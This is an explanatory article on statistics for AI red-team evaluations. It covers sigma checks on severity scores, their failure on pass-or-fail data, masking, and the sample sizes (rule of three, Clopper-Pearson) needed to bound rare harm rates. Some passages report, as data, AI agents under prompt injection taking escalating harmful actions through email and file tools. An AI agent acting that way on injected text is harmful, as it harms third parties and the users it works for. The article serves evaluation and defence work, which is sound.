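# Sigma checks and sample sizes for rare failures in AI red-team evaluations

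## The sigma rule and what a red-team sample measures

AI red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system produce harmful behaviour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a slightly broader glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, which covers any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system. Red-team tests are few compared with real use, so they can miss rare failures that appear after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day.

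A statistical rule of thumb treats one extreme observation in a small sample as a sign that a normal (bell-shaped) curve understates the largest deviations. An evaluator can use this check on red-team tests to show that a normal model is wrong, but not to show that rare, severe failures are absent. Showing that a harm rate is no higher than the rate of the rule's "4-sigma" events takes roughly 47,000 to 95,000 independent trials without a single failure, not 15,000.

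### The rule and its two numbers

Suppose a grader, the person or model that judges the outputs, scores ten of them for severity from 0 to 10 and gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 8. The mean is 30/10 = 3. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. To calculate it, we square the ten differences from 3 and add them to get 36, divide by nine (one fewer than the number of scores) to get 4, and take the square root to get 2. A z-score is an observation's distance from the mean in standard deviations, so the output that scored 8 has a z-score of (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5. Statisticians write the standard deviation as the Greek letter sigma, so this output is called "a 2.5-sigma event".

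A normal curve is a symmetric, bell-shaped curve defined by its mean and standard deviation. About 68% of observations lie within one standard deviation of the mean, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. About 1 in 81 lies more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, so one such score among ten is mildly surprising.

The sigma rule treats that kind of surprise as a warning that a normal curve understates how large the largest deviations get. The warning applies to a 3-sigma event in substantially fewer than 300 observations, or a 4-sigma event in substantially fewer than 15,000. The usual reference statement of the rule presents it as a back-of-the-envelope test that is easy to compute and explain, but cites no source. The missing source matters less because anyone can derive both numbers from the normal curve. *Table of normal tail probabilities*, by the mathematician John D. Cook,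 lists the two-sided probabilities. Halving them gives the one-sided probabilities, and dividing 1 by each probability gives the average number of draws per event.

| Distance from the mean | Probability, both sides | Draws per event | Probability, one side | Draws per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 standard deviations | 0.00269979 | 370 | 0.00134990 | 741 |
| More than 4 standard deviations | 0.0000633424 | 15,787 | 0.0000316712 | 31,574 |

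The figures 300 and 15,000 are rounded down from 370 and 15,787, the average number of draws it takes to see a 3-sigma and a 4-sigma event. Even in 15,787 draws from a normal curve, there is about a 37% chance of seeing no 4-sigma event. This is why the word "substantially" is necessary in the rule, and why 15,000 clean tests would not rule out a harm of that rarity. Existing test suites are much smaller. The eight audited in Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, hold between 250 and 2,100 items. Under a normal curve, even the largest would have only a 12% chance of containing a 4-sigma event, so the rule would apply if one did appear.

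NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* describes a formal test related to the sigma rule. It uses the same quantity, the largest distance from the sample mean in sample standard deviations, but its threshold depends on the number of observations and allows for the fact that the mean and standard deviation come from the same data. In NIST's worked example, seven of eight measurements of a uranium isotope lie near 200 and the last is 245.57. Its z-score is 2.47, above the one-sided threshold of 2.03, so the test flags it. The same formula gives a threshold of 2.18 for ten observations, so the severity score of 8 above would also count as an outlier. However, someone who runs Grubbs' test assumes that the data follow a normal distribution and checks whether the extreme point is an error. In red-teaming, the extreme output is what the testers were looking for. They should check it for a grading mistake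 and, if they find none, keep it and question whether the scores are normally distributed.

How much doubt one event justifies depends on how good the reasons for assuming normality were. In *Six sigma events* Cook imagines an analyst who is 99% sure that a quantity follows a normal curve and gives a 1% chance to a somewhat heavier-tailed alternative (a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation). An observation above 6 sigma is about 27,000 times as probable under the alternative, so odds of 99 to 1 for the normal curve become 272 to 1 against it. Above 4 sigma, the probability is 0.000597 under the alternative and 0.0000317 under the normal curve, a ratio of about 19, so the analyst would still favour the normal curve by roughly 5 to 1. A single 4-sigma event should therefore worry someone who assumed normality out of habit, but it need not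 change the mind of someone who had strong grounds for it.

Cook also points out that the rarity comes more from the normal assumption than from the number of sigmas. Without that assumption, a finite standard deviation guarantees only that at most 1/k² of the probability lies k or more standard deviations from the mean. At 4 sigma that limit is 1 in 16, nearly a thousand times the normal probability.

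### Why harm usually counts on one side

The thresholds of 300 and 15,000 count deviations in both directions, but for severity, only deviations toward greater harm are failures. The one-sided waits of 741 and 31,574 are therefore usually the right comparison. An evaluator who watches only the harmful side and still uses 15,000 has set the threshold about half as high as it should be, and will miss some events that should have been examined further.

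The choice also explains the range in the opening answer, which runs from three times 15,787 to three times 31,574. For harm, the upper end is normally the one to use. In a pass-or-fail test, "4-sigma" only sets a level of rarity, such as one failure in 31,574 trials, and doesn't mean that the failure lies four standard deviations from anything.

### Trials and harm rates

A red-team sample is a finite set of tests, and a trial is one independent test with a recorded outcome. The harm rate is the probability that a trial ends in a specified harm, given a stated sampling method and grading rule. Papers mostly report an estimate of this rate called the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a grader judged successful.

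Evaluators need to state all of this because, as Kaur argues, a harm rate depends on the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. An evaluator can change the rate by changing any of the last four, even if the model stays the same.

Deciding what counts as one trial causes the most trouble. It might be a prompt, a response, a conversation or a whole campaign. If an expert sends a hundred probes and adapts each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because they are not independent. Kaur's example from practice is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, which reports four flagged cases among 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But users receive responses, so they would care about the rate per response. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones. If a flag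 means that at least one of the five responses was harmful, the rate per response could be anything from 4/1,640 (0.24%) to 20/1,640 (1.2%).

Repeated sampling can change the quantity even more. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two attack methods in which one got a single response per prompt and the other got the best of 392. A prompt that succeeds on 1% of single tries succeeds at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. If every response had a 1 in 31,574 chance of being harmful, the 4-sigma level, the model would fail a best-of-392 test on about 1 prompt in 81, and an evaluator could truthfully report either number.

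NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population need larger error bars because the choice of questions adds random variation. Questions about rare failures are nearly always about the harm rate on prompts like the ones tested, rather than only on, say, the 500 prompts in the sample.

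The measured failure rate depends just as much on the grading rule. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied two cutoffs to the same 1-to-5 severity judgements of 1,040 responses. The attack success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as harmful and 1.3% when only the maximum score did. A difference that large makes a failure rate near 1% harder to interpret, and could outweigh every other source of error when the rate is near 1 in 30,000.

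Red-team testers often want an existence proof, an example showing that a bad behaviour is possible, and pick their attempts by hunch, as Chouldechova and colleagues note. A failure found that way is real, but the share of attempts that produced a failure means very little and doesn't estimate a harm rate, because nobody has said what the attempts are a sample of.

### What the normal curve would be describing

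Before running a sigma check, an evaluator has to decide which quantity the curve models. In red-teaming, the candidates include the severity scores, the sampling error of an estimated rate, and the spread of risk across prompts.

The sigma rule applies most naturally to severity scores, which grade how bad an output is instead of giving a pass-or-fail verdict. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 21 report harm scores, while 66 report attack success rates. The scores may also be far from normally distributed. One 0-to-10 model grader in their experiments gave scores mostly at the two ends of the scale. If 5% of outputs score 10 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. Every 10 then has a z-score of about 4.4, so a "4-sigma event" occurs in one trial out of twenty.

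*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) rates the harm done by AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email and file storage, on a seven-level scale from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6 (a chain of completed harmful actions that grows worse step by step). The scale can reveal harm that a pass-or-fail verdict misses. One defence cut the attack success rate from 40% to 0%, yet in one episode the agent still reached L4, an effect on another party, by a route that the benchmark's success test did not cover. The other episodes under that defence were all at L0. If the 110 episodes in this part of the study divide evenly between the defence and its baseline, the defended sample is 54 zeros and a single 4, with a mean of 0.073 and a standard deviation of 0.54. The 4 then has a z-score of 7.3. This correctly indicates that the scores are not normally distributed, but it gives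 no information about how bad the episode was. A lone L1 or L6 would also have a z-score of 7.3, because when all the other scores are equal, the z-score depends only on the sample size.

The normal curve is better justified for sampling error. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed across samples, even if each observation is only a pass or a fail. The usual error bar relies on this result. For an observed failure rate p in n trials, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Five failures in 520 trials give 0.96% plus or minus 0.84 points. With no failures, p and the standard error are both 0, so the interval has no width, as if the evaluator knew the rate was exactly zero. The interval also has no width when every trial fails.

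In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against using these intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. A threshold of a few hundred is far too low for rare harms. The simulations drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so they included almost none near 1 in 30,000. At the one-sided 4-sigma rate, 10,000 trials would produce 0.32 failures on average. About 73% of such samples would contain no failures and get the zero-width error bar.

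Risk also varies across prompts. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that one output sampled from that prompt shows the harmful behaviour, and they found that many prompts have a small but non-zero probability. This spread can matter even when the average doesn't change. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts on two Llama 2 chat models at different temperatures, a setting that controls how varied the outputs are. The average single-try success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature because more prompts went from practically zero risk to a small risk.

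Jones and colleagues tested a normal curve on this spread. They transformed each elicitation probability p into the score −log(−log p), fitted a normal curve to the scores of 100 to 1,000 prompts, and used it to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The prediction was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for a method that extrapolates from only the ten highest scores. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so neither is quite unbiased, but the normal curve's predictions were mostly too low, which gives a developer false reassurance.

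## Running the sigma check on red-team results

An evaluator can run the sigma check on a list of severity scores with nothing more than a spreadsheet:

1. Decide, before looking at the scores, to watch only the harmful side, and choose a threshold of 3 or 4 standard deviations.
2. Calculate the mean and the sample standard deviation.
3. Subtract the mean from the highest score and divide by the standard deviation. This gives the largest z-score.
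4. Compare that z-score with the number of scores, n.

The check raises an alarm if the largest z-score passes the threshold and n is far below the rule's limit. Otherwise, it raises no alarm.

Owiredu-Ashley published enough counts to run the sigma check on real episodes, graded from L0 (harmless) to L6 (an escalating chain). In 50 episodes with no defence, GPT-4o mini reached L0 in 15, L3 in four, L4 in 30 and L6 in one. If the levels are treated as the numbers 0 to 6, the scores total 138 and their mean is 138/50 = 2.76. The squared scores total 552, so the variance is (552 − 50 × 2.76²)/49 = 3.49 and the standard deviation is 1.87. The L6 episode has a z-score of (6 − 2.76)/1.87 = 1.73, and about 1 in 24 draws from a normal curve would be higher. The check therefore flags nothing, even though 31 of the 50 episodes reached L4 or worse.

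A z-score measures how far the worst output is from the others, so it falls when bad outputs are common. In a related set of 55 undefended episodes, 24 reached L4, and each had a z-score of 1.06. The single L4 episode among 55 defended episodes had the same level of harm but a z-score of 7.3.

Two seemingly minor choices can reverse the result. One is whether to include harmless outputs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on training models to give safe partial answers, reports severity only among unsafe responses, in four grades from negligible to high. If an evaluator likewise drops the 15 L0 episodes from the 50 above, the remaining 35 have a mean of 3.94 and a standard deviation of 0.48. The L6 episode then has a z-score of 4.27, so the check clearly flags it.

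The evaluator also has to choose a number for each level. L6 is worse than L5, but nobody has measured how much worse, and the four OpenAI grades come with no numbers. Scoring an escalating chain 100 instead of 6 raises its z-score among all 50 episodes from 1.73 to 6.87. An evaluator should therefore fix the scores and the set of outputs before running the check, and report them with the result.

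### Why the check is useless for pass-or-fail results

Most red-team results are pass-or-fail verdicts, and nothing stops someone from scoring a pass as 0 and a failure as 1 and running the same steps. Suppose one trial in n fails. The mean is 1/n. The failure lies 1 − 1/n above it and each of the n − 1 passes lies 1/n below it, so the squared differences add up to

(1 − 1/n)² + (n − 1)/n² = (n − 1)/n.

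Dividing by n − 1 gives a variance of 1/n and a standard deviation of 1/√n. The z-score of the failure is therefore

z = (1 − 1/n) × √n = (n − 1)/√n.

The harm rate doesn't appear in this formula, so the sigma value of a lone failure depends only on the number of trials and doesn't measure how surprising the failure is. A lone failure passes 3 sigma once there are 11 trials (10/√11 = 3.02) and 4 sigma once there are 18 (17/√18 = 4.01), whether the model fails once in twenty tries or once in a million. One failure would be a 15.7-sigma event in the smallest of the eight test suites that Kaur audited, which has 250 items, and a 45.8-sigma event in the largest, which has 2,100.

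With k failures in n trials and an observed rate p = k/n, the same calculation gives every failure a z-score of √((1 − p)/p) × √((n − 1)/n). The last factor is within about 1% of 1 for 50 or more trials, which leaves these values:

| Observed failure rate | z-score of every failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.0 |
| 1 in 17 (5.9%) | 4.0 |
| 1% | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 |

Once the observed failure rate is below 1 in 17, every failure counts as a "4-sigma event". The z-score also rises as the failure rate falls, which is the opposite of what a safety warning should do. In 100 trials, a 4-sigma alarm goes off exactly when one to five trials fail. A model with a 1% harm rate would trigger it in 63% of 100-trial samples, while a model with a 20% harm rate would almost never trigger it.

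A stricter definition of harm has the same perverse effect. Wan and colleagues' narrower cutoff lowered the failure rate from 4.6% to 1.3%, which raises the z-score of each failure from about 4.6 to 8.7 even though the responses are identical.

If there are no failures, every score is 0 and the standard deviation is 0, so step 3 divides 0 by 0. The z-score is therefore undefined for the result that evaluators most want to interpret. Six of the eight sets of episodes in Owiredu-Ashley's main experiment have this problem because every episode in them is at L0.

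The z-score of a pass-or-fail sample is calculated from the failure count k and the sample size n, so the sigma check adds no information beyond those two numbers. Kaur makes the general point with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that rescoring, aggregating or reformatting raw results cannot add evidence about the model. An evaluator should report k and n and work out which harm rates they are compatible with.

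### False alarms when the scores are normal

Severity scores on a fine scale are a fairer test of the check, because with them it could in principle distinguish a normal distribution from something else. But a large enough normal sample also contains extreme values. If one draw has probability q of passing the threshold, at least one of n independent draws passes it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a two-sided 3-sigma threshold, q is 0.0027, so the probability for 300 draws is 1 − 0.9973³⁰⁰ ≈ 56%. The table uses exact normal probabilities and assumes that the evaluator knows the true mean and standard deviation.

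| Normal scores in the sample | 3 sigma, both sides | 3 sigma, harmful side | 4 sigma, both sides | 4 sigma, harmful side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 13% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 56% | 33% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 74% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| 15,000 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 38% |

So at the rule's limits of 300 and 15,000, an event on one side or the other is more likely than not, even if the normal curve is exactly right. *Extreme values*, a tutorial from the statistical software company SAS, shows how common such events are. In 5,000 simulated samples of 1,000 normal values each, the largest value averaged about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and ranged from 2.3 to 5.2.

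What counts as "substantially fewer" depends on the false-alarm rate the evaluator accepts. If a false alarm in 5% of normal samples is acceptable, the evaluator can solve 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 for n. This gives about 19 scores for 3 sigma on both sides and about 810 for 4 sigma, roughly one-sixteenth and one-nineteenth of the limits in the rule. Checking only the harmful side doubles these sizes to about 38 and 1,620. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) gives a similar calculation for the high side alone, with a 5.3% chance that the largest of 40 normal values is 3 or more.

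These limits are a little too strict, because an evaluator has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from the same scores. An extreme score raises both, which lowers its own z-score, so a normal sample exceeds 3 sigma less often than calculated.

Grubbs's test allows for this. In the version that NIST gives, an observation is an outlier if its z-score is above

((n − 1)/√n) × √(t²/(n − 2 + t²)).

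For a one-sided test at 5%, t is the value that a draw from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability 0.05/n. With 56 scores, t is 3.29 and the threshold is 7.35 × 0.408 = 3.00. So a fixed 3-sigma threshold on the harmful side has a 5% false-alarm rate at 56 scores, not 38.

For large samples, Verma and Quiroz-Ruiz (2008), in *Critical values for 33 discordancy test variants for outliers in normal samples*, tabulate the thresholds directly. Their one-sided 5% threshold is 3.99 for 1,600 observations and just over 4.00 for 1,700. The correction matters a good deal at 3 sigma and hardly at all at 4:

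| Threshold | Largest n for 5% false alarms, true mean and standard deviation known | Largest n when the sample supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma, both sides | 19 | 37 |
| 3 sigma, harmful side | 38 | 56 |
| 4 sigma, both sides | 810 | about 870 |
| 4 sigma, harmful side | 1,620 | about 1,680 |

An evaluator with software has little reason to use fixed thresholds. The sigma rule uses two points to approximate the one-sided 5% threshold in Grubbs's test, which rises from 2.18 for ten scores to 3.21 for 100, 3.87 for 1,000, 4.41 for 10,000 and 4.64 for 30,000.

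The sigma rule and the formal test give different results on a worked example in NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*. The example has 54 values with a mean of 2.32 and a standard deviation of 1.18, and the largest value, 6.01, has a z-score of 3.12. The sigma rule flags this value because 54 is far fewer than 300. The two-sided Grubbs threshold at 5% is 3.16, so the formal test does not flag it. An evaluator who had decided beforehand to watch only the high side would use a threshold of 2.99 and would flag the value.

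The evaluator has to make that decision before seeing the results. Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools*, warn against choosing a test after inspecting the data, because almost any sample has some feature that looks exceptional if one looks for it. An evaluator who tries both versions, or several severity scales, and reports the one that raised an alarm no longer has a 5% false-alarm rate.

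Pearson and Chandra Sekar also distinguish outlier tests from tests of normality. An outlier test is for data that mostly come from one normal population, with perhaps one or two strays from elsewhere. If the whole population might not be normal, they recommend a test of normality instead. The sigma rule uses the largest z-score, which can be high in either case and doesn't indicate which. NIST also warns that its own outlier test may be picking up non-normal data rather than outliers, and recommends plotting the data against a normal curve as well. The difference matters for red-team scores because a stray might be a grading slip or an odd prompt, while a heavier tail means that worse outputs than any seen so far are more likely than the normal curve implies.

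How much false alarms matter depends on what the evaluator does next. Iglewicz and Hoaglin accept much looser rules for labelling a point as worth investigating than for discarding it. Rereading one transcript takes little time, so a 3-sigma alarm in 300 scores is enough reason to do it, but not enough to report that the scores have a heavy tail.

### Severe outputs that the check misses

Missed failures are the more serious problem, because evaluators can easily mistake a sample with no severe outputs for a sign that the model is safe. Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 is severe and an evaluator grades 1,000. The chance that the sample contains no severe output is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90%. No calculation on the scores from such a sample could reveal the flaw, because severe outputs haven't affected the mean, the standard deviation or the largest score. An evaluator who initially thought the model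 was 50% likely to have this flaw should still think it 47.5% likely after finding no severe output in 1,000. The evaluator would need to grade about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one severe output.

Pearson and Chandra Sekar use the analogy of a sailor who measures depth from a moving ship by dropping a weighted line at intervals. This works well if the seabed changes gradually, but it is dangerous if there may be tall pinnacles of rock, because the line can land on either side of one. To establish that a channel is clear, they say, the crew would have to drag it. A red-team sample has the same weakness if severe failures depend on narrow and unusual conditions, since ordinary outputs then contain no sign of them.

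The check can also miss a tail that is heavier throughout. The heavier-tailed alternative in *Six sigma events* produces values above 4 sigma about 19 times as often as a normal curve does. Even so, a sample of 1,000 scores from it would contain a 4-sigma event on the harmful side only 45% of the time, and a sample of 100 only 6% of the time. For a normal curve, the figure is 3% in a sample of 1,000. Finding at least one such event in 1,000 scores is therefore about 14 times as likely under the heavier curve, which is decent evidence for a heavier tail. Finding none is 55% likely under the heavier curve and 97% likely under the normal one, so it shifts the odds toward the normal curve by less than a factor of two.

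#### How an extreme score hides itself

Even a severe output in the sample may not trigger an alarm, because it inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. In the report's first example, the worst of ten outputs had a severity score of 8 and a z-score of 2.5. Replacing the 8 with a 10 raises the z-score only to 2.64. If the scale had no ceiling and the worst output scored 1,000, its z-score would be only 2.846.

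There is a limit, and a short argument gives it. Let the largest score lie a distance d above the mean. Differences from the mean always add up to zero, so the other n − 1 scores must lie a combined distance d below it. Their squared differences are smallest when they share this distance equally, at d/(n − 1) each, which adds d²/(n − 1) to the total. All the squared differences together therefore come to at least d² + d²/(n − 1) = d² × n/(n − 1). Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root shows that the standard deviation is at least d√n/(n − 1), so the z-score d/s can be no larger than

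(n − 1)/√n.

This is the z-score of a single failure in n pass-or-fail trials. Pearson and Chandra Sekar prove an equivalent limit and note that a sample reaches the maximum when all the observations but one are identical. One failure among passes meets this condition, as does one harmful episode among harmless ones, so the lone L4 in Owiredu-Ashley's defended episodes had the largest z-score possible for 55 scores.

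In a set of ten scores, none can be more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean, so a 3-sigma check can't flag the worst output however bad it is. Passing 3 sigma requires at least 11 scores, and passing 4 requires at least 18. Small samples are common when each trial is a long conversation or an expert's whole campaign, and a 4-sigma check on a dozen such trials can't flag any of them.

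#### How severe scores hide each other

Two severe outputs can keep each other from being flagged, an effect statisticians call masking. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example with ten values, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and two at 8.2 and 8.3. The two large values are clearly outliers, but their z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91.

Owiredu-Ashley's data contain a real case. Among GPT-4o mini's 35 harmful episodes with no defence, the single L6 had a z-score of 4.27. With a defence called spotlighting, which marks off untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, there were 31 harmful episodes: four at L3, 24 at L4, one at L5 and two at L6. The number of episodes at L5 or L6 rose from one to three, but the largest z-score fell to 2.99, so a 3-sigma check that flagged the L6 episode in the undefended run would have flagged nothing once spotlighting was added.

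More generally, at most 1/(1 + k²) of any set of numbers can lie k or more standard deviations above the mean. That is 1 in 10 for 3 standard deviations and 1 in 17 for 4. The check can therefore flag severe outputs only when they are rare in the sample. If more than 1 output in 17 gets the top severity score, no output can trigger a 4-sigma alarm, whatever the severity scale or sample size.

NIST's generalized test solves part of this problem. It removes the most extreme value, recalculates, and repeats until it has checked the maximum number of suspected outliers, which the evaluator sets in advance. In the example with 54 values, it finds three outliers at the 5% level, while the ordinary two-sided test stops at the first step and finds none.

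Iglewicz and Hoaglin prefer a modified z-score, which replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. They multiply the result by 0.6745 to put it on the usual scale and flag anything beyond 3.5. The two large values among their ten then score 25.9 and 26.3. This method suits measurements better than red-team grades, because when more than half of the scores are identical, the median distance is zero and the modified score is undefined. This happens in nine of the ten sets of episodes in Owiredu-Ashley's tables.

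Grading can remove the highest severity scores from the data before any of these calculations begin. When Owiredu-Ashley had three language models grade a sample of the episodes, all three gave L4 to every episode that the rule-based grader had graded L6. With those grades, the undefended sample would have no L6 episodes, and its largest z-score would fall from 1.73 to 0.70.

### What an evaluator can infer

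In the table below, a "small sample" has at most 56 scores for a 3-sigma threshold or about 1,680 for a 4-sigma threshold, which are the 5% limits for the harmful side. After an alarm in a small sample, the evaluator should first check that the extreme output was graded correctly and then examine the tail, for instance by estimating a tail index, which describes how slowly extreme values become rarer.

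| Data | Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Alarm | At least one trial failed, and fewer than about 1 in 10 (3 sigma) or 1 in 17 (4 sigma) did | Any claim about severity or about a heavy tail |
| Pass or fail | Silence, or no z-score | Nothing failed, or failures were common, or there were too few trials for an alarm | A low harm rate |
| Severity scores | Alarm in a small sample | Evidence that a normal curve understates the largest scores, unless the grade is wrong | An estimate of how often severe outputs occur or how bad the next one will be |
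| Severity scores | Alarm in a larger sample | A reason to reread the output and to apply the Grubbs threshold for that n | Rejection of the normal curve on the z-score alone |
| Severity scores | Silence | No single score stands far enough from the rest to pass the threshold | A normal tail, a low harm rate, or the absence of severe outputs from the sample or from later use |

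## How many samples a 4-sigma harm rate requires

For pass-or-fail results, an evaluator can skip z-scores and calculate which harm rates are compatible with k failures in n trials. The number of trials needed at the 4-sigma level depends on the goal. The table gives this number for the two-sided rate (1 in 15,787) and the one-sided rate (1 in 31,574), which is usually the right one for harm.

| Goal | Trials, both sides | Trials, harmful side |
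|---|---|---|
| Expect one failure on average | 15,787 | 31,574 |
| Have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | 47,300 | 94,600 |
| Show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, if no trial fails | 47,300 | 94,600 |
| Show the same with 99% confidence, if no trial fails | 72,700 | 145,400 |
| Show the same with 95% confidence, if one trial fails | 74,900 | 149,800 |
| Detect that one model has half the rate of another, with 80% power | 586,000 per model | 1.17 million per model |
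| Estimate the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value | 1.6 million | 3.2 million |
| For comparison: the 95% bound at 3 sigma, if no trial fails | 1,110 | 2,220 |

The sample sizes differ so much because each goal requires a different number of failures. An evaluator can bound a rate without seeing any failures, but needs about 55 across two models to detect a halving and about 100 to estimate a rate to within 10%. All the counts assume independent trials and error-free grading, so related prompts and grading errors usually raise the real requirement.

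### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p, all of n independent trials pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 2.996 and

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate after n trials with no harm is about 3/n. Solving the exact equation for n gives 47,293 trials for the two-sided 4-sigma rate and 94,587 for the one-sided rate. The shortcut 3/p gives 47,361 and 94,723, which is close enough for planning.

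The derivation also shows why two of the goals in the table need the same number of trials. If a model fails at rate p, a sample with a 95% chance of containing a failure has a 5% chance of containing none.

After 15,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.996/15,000, or about 1 in 5,000. That is more than three times the two-sided 4-sigma rate and more than six times the one-sided rate. A model that failed at exactly the two-sided rate would have a 39% chance of producing no failures in 15,000 trials, and at the one-sided rate the chance would be 62%.

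An evaluator who wants a different confidence level can replace the 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on small clinical studies, recommends the exact formula over the rule of three because it allows this. If α is the accepted chance of error, the bound after n clean trials is 1 − α^(1/n), or roughly ln(1/α)/n. The 3 in the rule of three becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 54% more trials, whereas lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many.

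Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of their methods, the rule's origin is unknown and it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. The review also warns that the rule can suggest an unobserved side effect is more common than it is. The rule gives an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. If one evaluator runs 250 clean trials on a model and another runs 2,100 on the same model, their bounds are 1.2% and 0.14%. The second bound is lower because that evaluator has more evidence, not because the model is safer.

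AI evaluators already use the rule to plan sample sizes. The plan for *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably AI agents act through network interfaces, calls for enough runs to support the claim that an agent causes damage less than 1% of the time. That takes a few hundred runs per condition (299 by the exact formula). Supporting the claim that the rate is below the 4-sigma harm rate would take roughly 160 to 320 times as many.

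### When some trials fail

The Clopper-Pearson method extends this reasoning to any number of failures. Its 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which k or fewer failures in n trials would have a 5% chance. For one failure, the equation is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

where the first term is the probability of no failures and the second the probability of exactly one. For small p the solution is about 4.74/n. In general, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet can compute directly. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves and not a normal approximation to them.

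| Failures | 95% upper bound | Trials to bound 1 in 15,787 | Trials to bound 1 in 31,574 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 47,300 | 94,600 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 74,900 | 149,800 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 99,400 | 198,800 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 122,400 | 244,800 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 166,000 | 331,900 |
| 10 | 16.96/n | 267,800 | 535,600 |

The pattern is the same at higher rates. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control policies on simulated robots, requires 45 trials with no failures to show with 90% confidence that a policy fails less than 5% of the time. It requires 77 trials if there is one failure and 105 if there are two.

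An evaluator might want to allow a failure or two because even good models can fail a zero-failure test. Suppose the test requires 47,293 trials with no failures. A model with half the two-sided 4-sigma rate passes only 22% of the time, and a model with a tenth of that rate passes 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a harm rate of about 1 in 922,000, 58 times lower than the rate the test is meant to rule out. If the evaluator instead runs 74,900 trials and allows one failure, the model with a tenth of the 4-sigma rate passes 92% of the time.

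The evaluator has to choose the number of trials before testing. The row for one failure applies only if the evaluator planned 74,900 trials from the start, not if they planned 47,300 and extended the test after seeing a failure.

The method also gives a 95% lower bound, which is the rate at which k or more failures would have a 5% chance of occurring. With no failures, this bound is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a drawback, since a non-zero lower bound on a small rate requires a very large sample. With one failure, the lower bound is about 0.051/n, which exceeds the two-sided 4-sigma rate when n is below about 810 and the one-sided rate when n is below about 1,620. At these same sample sizes, a 4-sigma event has a 5% chance of appearing in normal data. So a single correctly graded failure in 800 trials is enough to reject the claim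 that harm is as rare as a 4-sigma event, but supporting that claim takes about 47,300 trials with no failures.

### Why the usual error bar is too narrow

The usual error bar has zero width when there are no failures, and it is also badly wrong when there are only a few. With one failure in 1,000 trials, the observed rate is 0.1% and the standard error is √(0.001 × 0.999/1,000), also about 0.1%, so the 95% interval runs from −0.10% to 0.30%. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low. If the true rate were 0.30%, a sample of 1,000 would contain at most one failure 20% of the time, so seeing one failure is no reason to reject that rate.

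The Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, so its upper limit is nearly twice as high. This two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. An evaluator who cares only about the upper end can put the whole 5% there, which lowers the upper limit to 0.47%.

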